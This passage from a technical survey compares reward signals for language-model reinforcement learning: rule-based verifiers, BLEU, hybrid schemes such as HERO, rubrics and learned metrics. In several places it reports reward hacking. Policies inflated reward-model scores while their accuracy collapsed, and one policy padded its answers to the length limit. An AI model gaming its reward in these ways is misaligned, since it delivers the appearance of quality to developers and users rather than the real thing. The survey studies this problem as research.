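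The paper does not report an equally long run with a reward model, so R1-Zero shows that rule-based rewards are enough to produce a large gain in reasoning, but not that a reward model would have produced a smaller one. DeepSeek's published example of reward hacking comes from a reward model trained to score helpfulness. As training continued, the helpfulness score rose while the policy's results in programming contests fell. This is good evidence that optimizing for the score damaged another skill, but weaker evidence that the answers became less helpful, since contest results do not measure helpfulness.

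R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it scored only 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning and added two reward models for general requests. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs labeled by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and ensured that chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers individually marked safe or unsafe.

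These two models contributed rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because the team found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. During this stage R1's score rose from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 75.6% to 92.3% on ArenaHard, another chat benchmark. Its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

The preference rewards probably produced much of the improvement in chat, but the experiment does not isolate their effect because the stage also included rule-based rewards. The ArenaHard result needs further caution because DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the preference pairs using ArenaHard's own judging prompt. The policy was in effect trained on criteria similar to the benchmark's, although a different model judged the benchmark.

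A metric can reward a human preference directly if someone can define that preference precisely. To stop its model from mixing languages, DeepSeek rewarded the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the target language. This slightly lowered the model's coding results, but the team accepted the loss because people found the text easier to read.

### After R1

Lambert reports that most developers training on mathematics and code now use no learned reward model, because policies rarely over-optimise the direct checks they use instead. These developers still use a lot of preference training elsewhere in the process. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, similarly reports that simple accuracy rewards leave little room for reward hacking. It adds that rules fail in unusual cases, and that ByteDance therefore turned to language models as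 verifiers.

A more recent result casts doubt on how much the verifier itself contributes. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the type of reward separately. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved performance on mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. Open-ended tasks, however, improved substantially only with a reward model, while gains from a verifier levelled off regardless of the prompts.

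One possible explanation is that the base models could already solve many of the problems, and either reward was enough to bring out that ability. But the runs took only 20 to 27 GPU-hours each, compared with about 101,000 for R1-Zero, so they do not test DeepSeek's main worry that a policy would learn to exploit a trained scorer over a long run.

### BLEU and the users of Chatbot Arena

Verifiers need a task with a checkable result, and most requests to a chatbot have none. *BLEUBERI*, by Yapei Chang and colleagues, extends the case for metric rewards to such requests by using BLEU as the reward, comparing outputs with references written by strong language models.

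The researchers first tested whether BLEU scores match human preferences. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Several language models wrote reference answers to the prompts. After removing ties, very short texts and prompts that some of these models refused to answer, the researchers had 889 prompts, each with two answers and a vote. They treated the answer with the higher BLEU score as the metric's choice.

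| Scorer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from a model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
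| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% (75.6% in the paper's introduction) |

The paper gives two figures for the larger reward model. The higher one is more likely to be right, because it appears beside the 8B model's figure in the account of the experiment. BLEU with five references trails the larger model by 3.4 points if the higher figure is right, and by 1.4 if the lower one is. With 889 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so "almost as good" is a fair description in both cases.

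In one example, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, with the answer in both Ukrainian and English. The preferred answer, like the reference, gave 6.1 billion and labelled the two languages. Its BLEU score was 0.18, against 0.10 for the other answer. When the reference is good, word overlap can reflect correct facts and a suitable format.

The agreement depended on the subject. In a larger set of 18,219 examples, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. The researchers attribute this partly to the many ways of writing the same mathematical expression. If the reference ends in "x = 1/2", BLEU gives "x = 0.5" little credit, while a wrong answer in the same form as the reference can match most of its wording.

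Agreement also tended to be lower for reference models whose references differed more in length from the answers they were used to score (a correlation of −0.78). Gemini was among the strongest models in the test, but its references were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's.

BLEU's brevity penalty may explain part of this. When the reference is 4.5 times as long as an answer, the penalty cuts the score to about 3% of what it would otherwise be. Making the answer 10% longer then raises the score by about half, even if the fractions of matching words stay the same. With a reference 1.6 times as long, the same change raises the score by about 16%. BLEU therefore partly measures length when the reference is much longer than the answer.

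### Training on BLEU

The researchers then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They drew 50,000 prompts, mostly for writing tasks, from Tülu 3's imitation-training data and kept the 5,000 on which the policy's answers had the lowest BLEU scores before this training. Each prompt had one reference from the original collection. The policy generated eight answers per prompt, and training made one pass through the prompts.

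For comparison, they trained other copies of the policy on the same prompts with the 8B reward model. For two of the three base models, they also trained copies with random numbers as the reward. The random runs matter because earlier researchers had found that random rewards could improve some Qwen models at mathematics. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the results on four benchmarks of general instructions. The table gives the averages.

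| Base model | Before training | Random reward | BLEU reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 35.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 25.8 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | not tested | 32.2 | 31.6 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, training with BLEU as the reward produced about nine tenths of the gain from training with the reward model. Most of the remaining gap came from MT-Bench, a benchmark of only 80 questions, where the reward model led by 76.8 to 70.8. On the other three benchmarks, the two were within about half a point of each other. The reward model led more clearly on the 3B model but did slightly worse than BLEU on Llama.

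BLEU's success depended on the choice of prompts. In a smaller trial with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 after training on the hardest ones, 40.7 on a random selection and 33.4 on the easiest, which was below its starting score. Selecting the prompts by BLEU could have put the reward model at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the prompts that the reward model scored lowest. After training with the reward model on these prompts, the average was almost the same for the 7B model, at 45.8, and slightly lower for the 3B model, at 35.4. For Llama it fell from 31.6 to 27.8, which was below the score before training. The original selection had therefore not disadvantaged the reward model.

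On creative tasks, the 7B model scored 66.7 when trained with BLEU and 67.2 when trained with the reward model, so there was little sign that matching a single reference made the policy less creative.

These experiments were small by current standards. Each answer had a limit of 512 tokens, and training on 5,000 prompts took 1,250 steps. A run that short gives a policy little time to find flaws in a scorer. The training prompts were also mainly writing tasks, where BLEU agreed best with people, so the results provide little evidence of how well BLEU would work as a reward for mathematics.

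### Facts and human readers

A metric that counts words doesn't measure factual accuracy, so the researchers tested the 7B policies for it separately with VeriScore. This tool extracts factual claims from an answer and searches the web for support. Its score combines the share of claims that are supported with whether the answer makes enough supported claims.

| Set of questions | Imitation | Reward model | BLEU |
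|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (current facts) | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The policy trained on BLEU scored slightly higher than the one trained on the reward model on the two sets that call for long answers. The two policies tied on FreshQA because a larger share of the BLEU-trained policy's claims had support (64%, compared with 56%), while the other policy made more claims in total. The BLEU-trained policy wrote about half as much. Two of the sets had only 100 questions each, so leads of two to four points are suggestive at most. VeriScore also does not test whether an answer addresses the question. When asked about the world's oldest living person, all three policies named the same woman, and each gave a different birth date that failed the check.

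Two human annotators compared answers from the BLEU and reward-model policies on 120 prompts, without knowing which policy had produced which answer. The researchers had removed opening phrases such as "Certainly!" and "Sure!", which would have revealed the policy. One annotator rated the BLEU answer at least as good as the reward-model answer in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%.

These percentages count ties in BLEU's favour, so two equally good policies would score above 50%. The second annotator preferred the reward-model answer outright in the remaining 47.5% of comparisons, so BLEU won more often than it lost only if ties made up less than 5% of that annotator's judgements. For the first annotator, the threshold is 35%. The two annotators agreed only modestly on the 63 pairs where both stated a preference (0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

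Both annotators were co-authors of the paper, although they had not helped set up the task or seen any outputs beforehand. Their judgements make a large difference in quality unlikely, but there are too few to show that the policies are equally good.

The opening phrases also show the advantage of a reward that developers can inspect. The 3B policy trained on BLEU began 52% of its answers with "Certainly!". The researchers could check whether the phrase was a trick to raise the score by searching the references, and found it in fewer than 1% of them. They think training more likely amplified a slight bias left by the base model's original training, although the base model rarely used the phrase. The 3B policy trained on the reward model began 71% of its answers with "Sure!". Developers can't tell whether that phrase raises the score by reading the reward model's parameters, though they could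 score answers with and without it.

### The price of a score

In *BLEUBERI*'s timings, the fastest version of BLEU scores an answer in 0.0008 seconds, while the 8B reward model takes 0.039 seconds, nearly 50 times as long. The time saved was small in practice because the main experiment scored only 40,000 answers per policy, which at these speeds takes about half a minute with BLEU and 26 minutes with the reward model. BLEU also leaves the GPU's memory free for the policy.

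Training a reward model adds compute, but much less than the reinforcement learning itself uses. For the 8B version of Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues trained the reward model in 9 hours on eight GPUs, while the reinforcement learning took 65 hours on the same number. These figures leave out the cost of collecting preference pairs, which is high when people judge them.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that rule-based checks need no GPU memory but tend to be slow, so the team ran them alongside other work to reduce waiting. Checks of real software projects took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them, which the report gives as the reason R1 improved only slightly in software engineering.

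Good checks also take work to build. For several thousand contest problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generated test inputs. The team discarded any test that rejected a known correct solution, then selected tests that caught known incorrect solutions.

For BLEU, the main expense is the references. *BLEUBERI* puts the cost of extra references for its 50,000 prompts at about $350, including $237 for Claude's. Human preference labels for as many prompts would cost far more. However, cheap references may need checking. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), a later project on open-ended writing, scored its references and discarded examples where the reference did poorly on both content and style.

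### Preferences inside the references

BLEU needs no preference labels, but it measures similarity to reference answers, and somebody has to decide what a good reference looks like. In *BLEUBERI*, people wrote 45% of the references in the pool of prompts, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT on human preferences, so a policy that learns to resemble its answers indirectly learns some of those preferences.

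In the agreement test, BLEU's accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the reference. With a reference from Claude or GPT-4o, BLEU matched users' votes more than 72% of the time. With one from the smallest model, it matched them 60.9% of the time, which was worse than always choosing the longer answer. Most of the information about quality in BLEU scores, beyond length, must therefore have come from the reference.

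An experiment in the paper's appendix supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained policies to imitate the references, without any reward, for as many steps as in reinforcement learning. Imitation averaged 45.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 44.6 for BLEU. On the 3B model it scored 37.7, higher than either BLEU or the reward model, and on Llama it was level with BLEU. The researchers point out that no comparison is completely fair because the two methods use data so differently. Still, a developer who has good references can apparently get most of the benefit without using BLEU as a reward.

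A stronger model did not always write more useful references. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 prompts with references from different sources:

| Source of the reference | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| Original Tülu 3 collection | 45.3 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

References from a fairly small Llama model were nearly as useful as Claude's, while Gemini's produced almost no improvement over the starting score of 34.3. Length is again a likely reason, because Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens and the policy could write no more than 512.

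The paper reports a correlation of 0.34 between how well each model's references agreed with users and how well the resulting policy performed. With only five models, this correlation could easily be due to chance. A developer therefore cannot choose references by the agreement test alone and also needs to try them in training.

The original collection, nearly half of which was written by humans, gave the best result. Training on only the human-written part would help show whether a policy needs preferences from other models. The writers' ideas of a good answer would still shape the reward.

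In mathematics, a reference answer such as 77 doesn't specify tone, length or layout, and any reasoning that reaches it earns the same reward. This freedom let R1-Zero develop its own way of solving problems, but also meant that training did little to make its output readable.

Using BLEU as the reward for general requests requires reference answers better than the policy's own. The developer of a small model can generate them with a stronger model for a few hundred dollars. The developer of the strongest model doesn't have that option and would have to pay people to write them. BLEUBERI acknowledges that good references for complex, open-ended tasks can cost more than preference judgements.

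## The case for combining the two

A program that checks mathematical answers seldom accepts a wrong one, but it can reject a right one written in an unexpected form. A reward model tends to make the opposite mistake, giving high scores to convincing wrong answers. If the two scorers fail on different answers, a developer can use each to correct the other. *BLEUBERI* provides some evidence of this outside mathematics, finding that BLEU and a reward model combined agreed with human judgments better than either did alone.

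*DeepSeek-R1* mostly used the two rewards on different prompts. Scoring the same answer in both ways is harder, and *Tülu 3* got noisier results when it added the scores together. Later work has focused on better ways to combine them.

### Opposite mistakes

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured the mistakes of several scorers on 250 mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a program to check. Three language models answered each problem, and about half of the 750 answers were right. The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, was built for mathematics. The researchers turned its scores into verdicts by accepting every answer at or above a threshold.

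| Scorer | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted (false positives) | Verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 10.1% | 0.3% | 53.6% |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| Flexible rule | 68.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Language model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 70.9% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 74.9% |
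| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 71.9% |

Accuracy depended heavily on how well the rule was written. The strict rule rejected a correct list of four number pairs because each pair was in its own answer box, while the flexible rule accepted it. Even the flexible rule missed almost a third of the correct answers.

With a threshold of 1, the reward model accepted most of those answers but also nearly half of the wrong ones. With a threshold of 7, it still accepted 18.1% of the wrong answers and recognised fewer right answers than the flexible rule did. It would therefore be a poor replacement for that rule, especially since, in theory, false positives can misdirect training while false negatives mostly slow it.

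However, a reward model can be useful without a good threshold if it ranks right answers above wrong ones for the same problem. Tao and colleagues tested this on answers from one step of training, treating the rule's labels as correct. In the median group of answers to a problem, a right answer had a 92% chance of outscoring a wrong one. The mean was 79%, and in about one group in seven the ranking was close to chance. The test used problems that the rule could check, so it is weaker evidence about problems the rule can't check, where a developer would most need help.

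### Ranking within the rule's verdicts

Tao and colleagues presented their method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The rule first sorts the answers to a problem into accepted and rejected. The reward model then ranks the answers inside each set, and a step called stratified normalisation squeezes its scores into a narrow band:

rejected answer: reward = −α + 2α × (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)

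accepted answer: reward = (1 − β) + 2β × (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)

Here s is the reward model's score, and the lowest and highest scores come from the same set. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. With α and β at 0.05, rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers between 0.95 and 1.05.

Suppose that a policy writes four answers and the rule accepts only the first.

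| Answer | Rule | Reward model's score | HERO reward | Advantage with HERO | Advantage with the rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts | 3 | 0.95 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| B | Rejects | 5 | 0.05 | −0.45 | −0.58 |
| C | Rejects | 2 | 0.00 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| D | Rejects | −1 | −0.05 | −0.70 | −0.58 |

Answer A is alone in its set, so its score is the lowest in the set and it earns 0.95. The reward model scored B higher than A, but B still receives a far lower reward. If B is a correct answer that the rule failed to recognise, HERO only partly corrects the mistake, because B's advantage is still negative and training still makes B less likely.

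The method makes a bigger difference when the rule accepts or rejects all the answers. If it rejects all four, the rule alone provides no signal. With reward model scores of 5, 2, 2 and −1, HERO gives rewards of 0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05, which GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation turns into advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. These are as large as in any other group. The narrow band therefore limits the reward model's influence only in groups with both accepted and rejected answers. In other groups, the reward model alone determines what the policy learns, whatever the value of α.

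HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely:

weight = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + e^(−k(σ − σ̄)))

The spread σ is the standard deviation of the scores for one problem, and σ̄ is its running average over problems. The main text sets the minimum weight at 0.5, the maximum at 2 and k at 5, though the appendix lists 0.4, 3 and 6. With the main text's settings, a problem with an average spread gets a weight of 1.25. A spread 0.5 above average gives 1.89, and one 0.5 below gives 0.61.

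The published formula multiplies the rewards by this weight, which would have no effect in standard GRPO because GRPO cancels such scaling. The paper calls the step "advantage reweighting", so the training code may apply the weight after the cancellation. Using the weight raised the average score on four easily checked tests from 60.8 to 62.0, and the score on a harder test of 250 problems from 69.4 to 73.2. The second gain is about ten problems, so it could be due to chance.

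### Three training sets, three rewards

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba. The researchers first trained it to imitate 2,000 of its own correct solutions, then ran GRPO from that checkpoint with the reward model, the flexible rule or HERO. One training set had 2,000 problems whose generated solution had passed the rule's check, another had 2,000 whose solution had failed, and a third had 1,000 of each. A solution can fail because it is wrong or because its form is unusual, so the second set, called "hard-to-verify", probably includes problems that were just hard to solve.

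Four of the tests had answers that a program could check. For the other two, which had 250 and about 750 problems, GPT-4o compared each output with the known answer. The table gives the average for each group of tests.

| Training problems | Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | Hard-to-verify tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Checkpoint before GRPO) | | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
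| | Rule | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| | Rule | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| | Rule | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every comparison. Its largest lead was 9.2 points over the rule-based reward, on the hard-to-verify tests after training on easy-to-verify problems. After training on hard-to-verify problems, it led the better of the other two rewards by only about 2 points.

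The reward model beat the rule once, by 55.1 to 47.4, on the easy tests after training on hard-to-verify problems. In that case, training with the rule left the policy slightly worse than before GRPO, probably because the rule rejected so many answers that few groups gave a useful signal. The reward model's scores on all four easy tests are identical for the hard and mixed training sets, so one row may be a copying error.

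With a weaker base model, OctoThinker-8B, the reward model did better than the rule in five of the six comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. HERO's averages were 2.0 to 5.6 points above the better of the two.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from ranking the rejected answers. Using the reward model's scores only among those answers gave 61.4 on the easy tests and 68.4 on the hard one, compared with 59.4 and 62.2 for what appears to be the reverse, using the scores only among accepted answers. This fits the rule's errors, nearly all of which are correct answers it rejected. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one made little difference.

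But a better verifier could produce much of the same gain. Tao and colleagues also had an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judge each answer right or wrong, and trained on its verdicts. On the hard-to-verify tests, this scored 62.5 after training on easy-to-verify problems and 63.3 after training on a mix, compared with 66.3 and 64.1 for HERO. With mixed training, these yes-or-no verdicts, which were more tolerant than the rule-based verifier's, closed most of the gap between that verifier and HERO. The graded scores mattered more after training on easy-to-verify problems, where HERO led by about 4 points on both groups of tests.

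The reward model on its own could also fail badly. In one run on hard-to-verify problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, one of the easy tests, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and close to zero by step 150. On problems the rule could check, accuracy settled at around 80%. The scores in the table are much too high for a collapsed policy, so they must come from before a collapse or from runs that avoided one.

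AceMath, like most reward models for mathematics, learned largely from answers that a program had already checked. HERO therefore combines a check for correctness with a learned estimate of correctness. The estimate is useful because it covers answers that the check cannot parse, but the experiment does not show whether human preferences about clarity or style would help a policy learn mathematics.

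### The trouble with a plain sum

Tao and colleagues also tried adding the two scores with fixed weights. Giving the rule 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight produced averages of 57.6, 58.7 and 55.9 on the easy tests, and between 60.2 and 61.4 on the 250-problem hard test. The rule alone scored 58.3 and 61.0, so at best the weighted sum did about as well. HERO, which uses the same two scores, reached 62.0 and 73.2.

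When the two rewards are added, a high enough score from the reward model can lift a wrong answer above a right one. With equal weights, answer A from the earlier example gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and answer B, which the rule rejected, gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. To avoid this, according to *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026), the weight on correctness must exceed the weight on the learned score multiplied by the range of the learned scores. If those scores span 6 points, correctness needs more than 86% of the total weight. AceMath's average score rose by over 25 points in the collapsed run, so even 90% might not have been enough.

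*GDPO* (2026) identifies another problem with summing rewards. GRPO rescales the total, which can erase the difference between passing one check and passing two. For example, if two answers are graded on two checks worth one point each and the first answer earns nothing, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one point or two (dividing by one instead of two in the standard deviation). The proposed remedy is to rescale each reward within the group before adding them, which gives the second answer 0.71 for one point and 1.41 for two. This preserves more information, but as Pronesti and colleagues note, it still doesn't guarantee that a right answer ranks above a wrong one.

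Their own method ignores the sizes of the scores. It ranks answers by correctness, breaks ties with a process reward model (a learned model that scores the steps of an answer), and spaces the advantages evenly from 2 down to −2. On a task of judging whether medical trials have flaws that could distort their results, average accuracy was 57.7% with the correctness reward, 54.7% with the process model and 59.5% with the combined ranking. On general medical questions, the combination raised accuracy from 62.7% to 65.2%. A rival method that could check individual reasoning steps with a program reached 60.8% on the trial task, so additional verification helped more than a learned score where it was available.

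Spacing advantages evenly causes a problem when few answers in a group are right. If one answer in four is right, the advantages are 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, so training makes the highest-ranked wrong answer more likely. HERO avoids this by keeping every rejected answer's advantage below zero in such a group. *VeriGate* (2026) uses only the verifier when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses a process reward model when the verifier gives every answer zero.

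A richer reward also has to be worth the extra compute. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* studied a reward that judges each partial solution by generating several ways of finishing it. These continuations made up 91% of the generated text, so the compute used for 50 updates would have been enough for 584 updates with a simple check of the final answer. A reward model uses much less compute because it only reads the answer. Still, HERO ran a 7-billion-parameter scorer on every output of a 4-billion-parameter policy, so a fair comparison would let the rule-only policy train longer.

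### Checklists for open-ended requests

These methods need a program that can check the answer. For open-ended requests, developers can instead write a rubric, a list of simpler questions about what makes a response good, and have a language model answer them. People can read the criteria, as with a metric, but a trained model applies them, as with a reward model.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, guided by a reference answer. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but doctors would start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. In the seven-item rubric for this question, using the formula and recommending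 about 150 are essential, explaining why the first dose is only partial is important, and ignoring the danger of overcorrection is a pitfall.

In the simplest version, a judge model marks each item as met or not, and

reward = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

Essential items weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9, and the weights for this question add up to 5.3. An answer that applies the formula and uses the patient's data correctly, but recommends the full 780 and meets no other item, earns 1.7 / 5.3, or 0.32. If the rubric has only one item and a program judges it, the scoring formula gives an ordinary verifiable reward. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall, but it is harder to tell how the judge arrived at a rating.

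The researchers trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO. In the most informative comparison, they trained it on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
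| Judge's rating, with a model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Judge's rating, with a model-written rubric based on a reference | 35.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a doctor-written rubric | 34.8% |

Gunjal and colleagues say that even the weakest rubric clearly beat the reference answer, but the difference was 0.3 points. Showing the judge a reference added 7.8 points to the plain rating, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. Much of the benefit therefore came from having a good answer available, as it did with BLEU. The weights seem to have mattered little. In a related test, the full rubric scored 37.2%, the same rubric without importance labels 38.8%, and one with only the essential items 34.9%.

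In the larger experiment, the best rubric method improved on the plain rating by up to 31% on HealthBench, in relative terms, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Some of the HealthBench gain may reflect answers that suit the judge, because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics and the same model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and testing. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have fixed answers.

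None of these comparisons included a preference reward model. *Open Rubric System* (2026) compared its judge with several on four benchmarks that test whether a scorer picks the better of two answers. The judge compares the answers using a rubric adapted to them, repeats the comparison with the order reversed, and records a tie if the verdicts conflict. It consistently agreed with the benchmarks' labels more often than strong reward models did. This is evidence about judging pairs, and a policy trained on the rubric could still exploit it. *Open Rubric System* had also refined its general rubric on a separate set of preference data, so the criteria are themselves partly based on preference comparisons.

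Rubrics can also be combined with programs. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a system that writes a rubric and short checking programs for each prompt. The programs test strict requirements, and the reward combines their results with the rubric score and an overall rating. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), reports that one project got better results by using verifiable rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open-ended questions than by using either type of reward alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

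### A small scorer with a reference

A judge model has to read every output, which takes a lot of compute when GRPO generates several for each prompt. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tried a much smaller scorer, PrefBERT, with 150 million parameters. It reads a reference answer and the policy's answer together and predicts a quality rating. It was trained with a squared-error loss on 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Despite its name, PrefBERT is a learned metric like COMET, trained on these ratings rather than on preference pairs.

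The researchers used it as the reward for training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 29,500 prompts, including questions from Reddit and general instructions. They trained other copies with ROUGE-L, BERTScore or a 3-billion-parameter preference reward model as the reward. GPT-4 then rated the outputs from 1 to 5 on the full test set, and four people did the same for 150 prompts. The table shows how often an answer received at least a 4.

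| Reward | Good answers according to GPT-4 | Good answers according to people | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 53.2% | 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 47.9% | 41.5% | 180 |
| Preference reward model | 71.6% | 31.7% | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 70.7% | 51.0% | 258 |

GPT-4 rated the policy trained with PrefBERT and the one trained with the reward model about equally, but people liked the reward-model policy less than the original model. The reward model gave higher scores to longer answers, and by step 60 the policy trained with it was already writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. The human raters found these answers padded. GPT-4 apparently also gives higher ratings to longer answers, so a developer who relied on it alone would have missed the problem.

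The human ratings need some caution because the four raters also wrote the paper, and although the model names were hidden, a 710-word answer is easy to recognise. PrefBERT's overall figures, 51.0% good answers and an average rating of 3.36, also cannot be right as printed, because its figures for the three separate datasets are all higher, at 55% to 60% and 3.5 to 3.6. PrefBERT scores higher than the other rewards with either set of figures.

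GPT-4 rated the policy worse after training with ROUGE-L as the reward, whereas *BLEUBERI* had found that BLEU could nearly match a reward model. The references probably explain much of the difference. Many of those used here were casual Reddit answers or the output of an older OpenAI model, and a policy trained to imitate them did worst with human raters. PrefBERT used the same references, but it had been trained on ratings to judge an answer against a reference, so it depended less on the references' wording.

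The experiment does not show that ratings are better training data than comparisons, because PrefBERT also had references, which the preference reward model lacked, and the two models differed in size and training data. A preference model trained on pairs of similar length might have prevented the worst of the padding.

### One tool, two communities

PrefBERT is hard to classify because the usual categories overlap. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of tool. Their developers face the same choices about data and labels, and both can reward length or style instead of quality. BLEURT, a learned metric from 2020, was used as a reward for translation systems a year later with no change of purpose. Gehrmann supports the argument with two small experiments comparing older metrics with newer language models.

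The first used the difficult part of a benchmark for reward models, where a scorer has to pick the translation that people rated higher. Nobody had tried a translation metric on it. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter relative of COMET from 2022, against the benchmark's two best models.

| Translation | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
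| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

CometKiwi won clearly on translations into Chinese and came within a point of the best model on translations into German. It lost on both sets of translations into English, where random guessing would have scored 50%. Its average over the four sets is 68%, compared with about 72% for each of its two rivals. This is a strong result for its size, and CometKiwi is worth considering for training a policy to translate into Chinese. The result does not show that metrics are better in general. The two rivals were also general language models acting as judges and had not been trained as reward models.

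The second experiment used SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgements of summaries in several languages. The task was to decide whether the article supports everything in its summary. A metric trained on SEAHORSE's training data had a correlation of 0.59 with the human judgements. The correlation was 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six language models, 0.47 for GPT-5, and 0.13 for ROUGE-L.

The trained metric had an advantage because it was trained on thousands of judgements collected in the same way, so it could learn the raters' habits as well as the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the two models rely on similar features of the text. It may instead be that some of the human labels are wrong and the models agree on the right answer. Gehrmann accepts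 that flaws in the labels could have lowered the models' scores, and concludes only that it is unclear whether such judges have caught up with dedicated metrics. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Gehrmann recommends that researchers test each new scorer on both kinds of benchmark and report whether the size of its scores is meaningful, which most reward-model benchmarks don't test. Gehrmann does not call for merging the two fields. Once a policy has trained on a score, that score no longer reliably measures the policy's quality, so developers still need a separate metric kept out of training.

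## Does comparing outputs capture finer differences than scoring them?

COMET and PrefBERT learned from ratings of single outputs, while a preference reward model learns from comparisons between outputs. Supporters of comparisons argue that training on them teaches a scorer to detect smaller differences in quality. That would matter most late in training, when a policy's outputs for one prompt are all about equally good. Their argument is partly about the mathematics of the loss and partly about how people judge.

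### Harsh raters and hard prompts

Suppose answer A deserves 7 points out of 10 and answer B deserves 6. A strict rater gives every answer 2 points less than it deserves, and a lenient rater gives every answer 1 point more.

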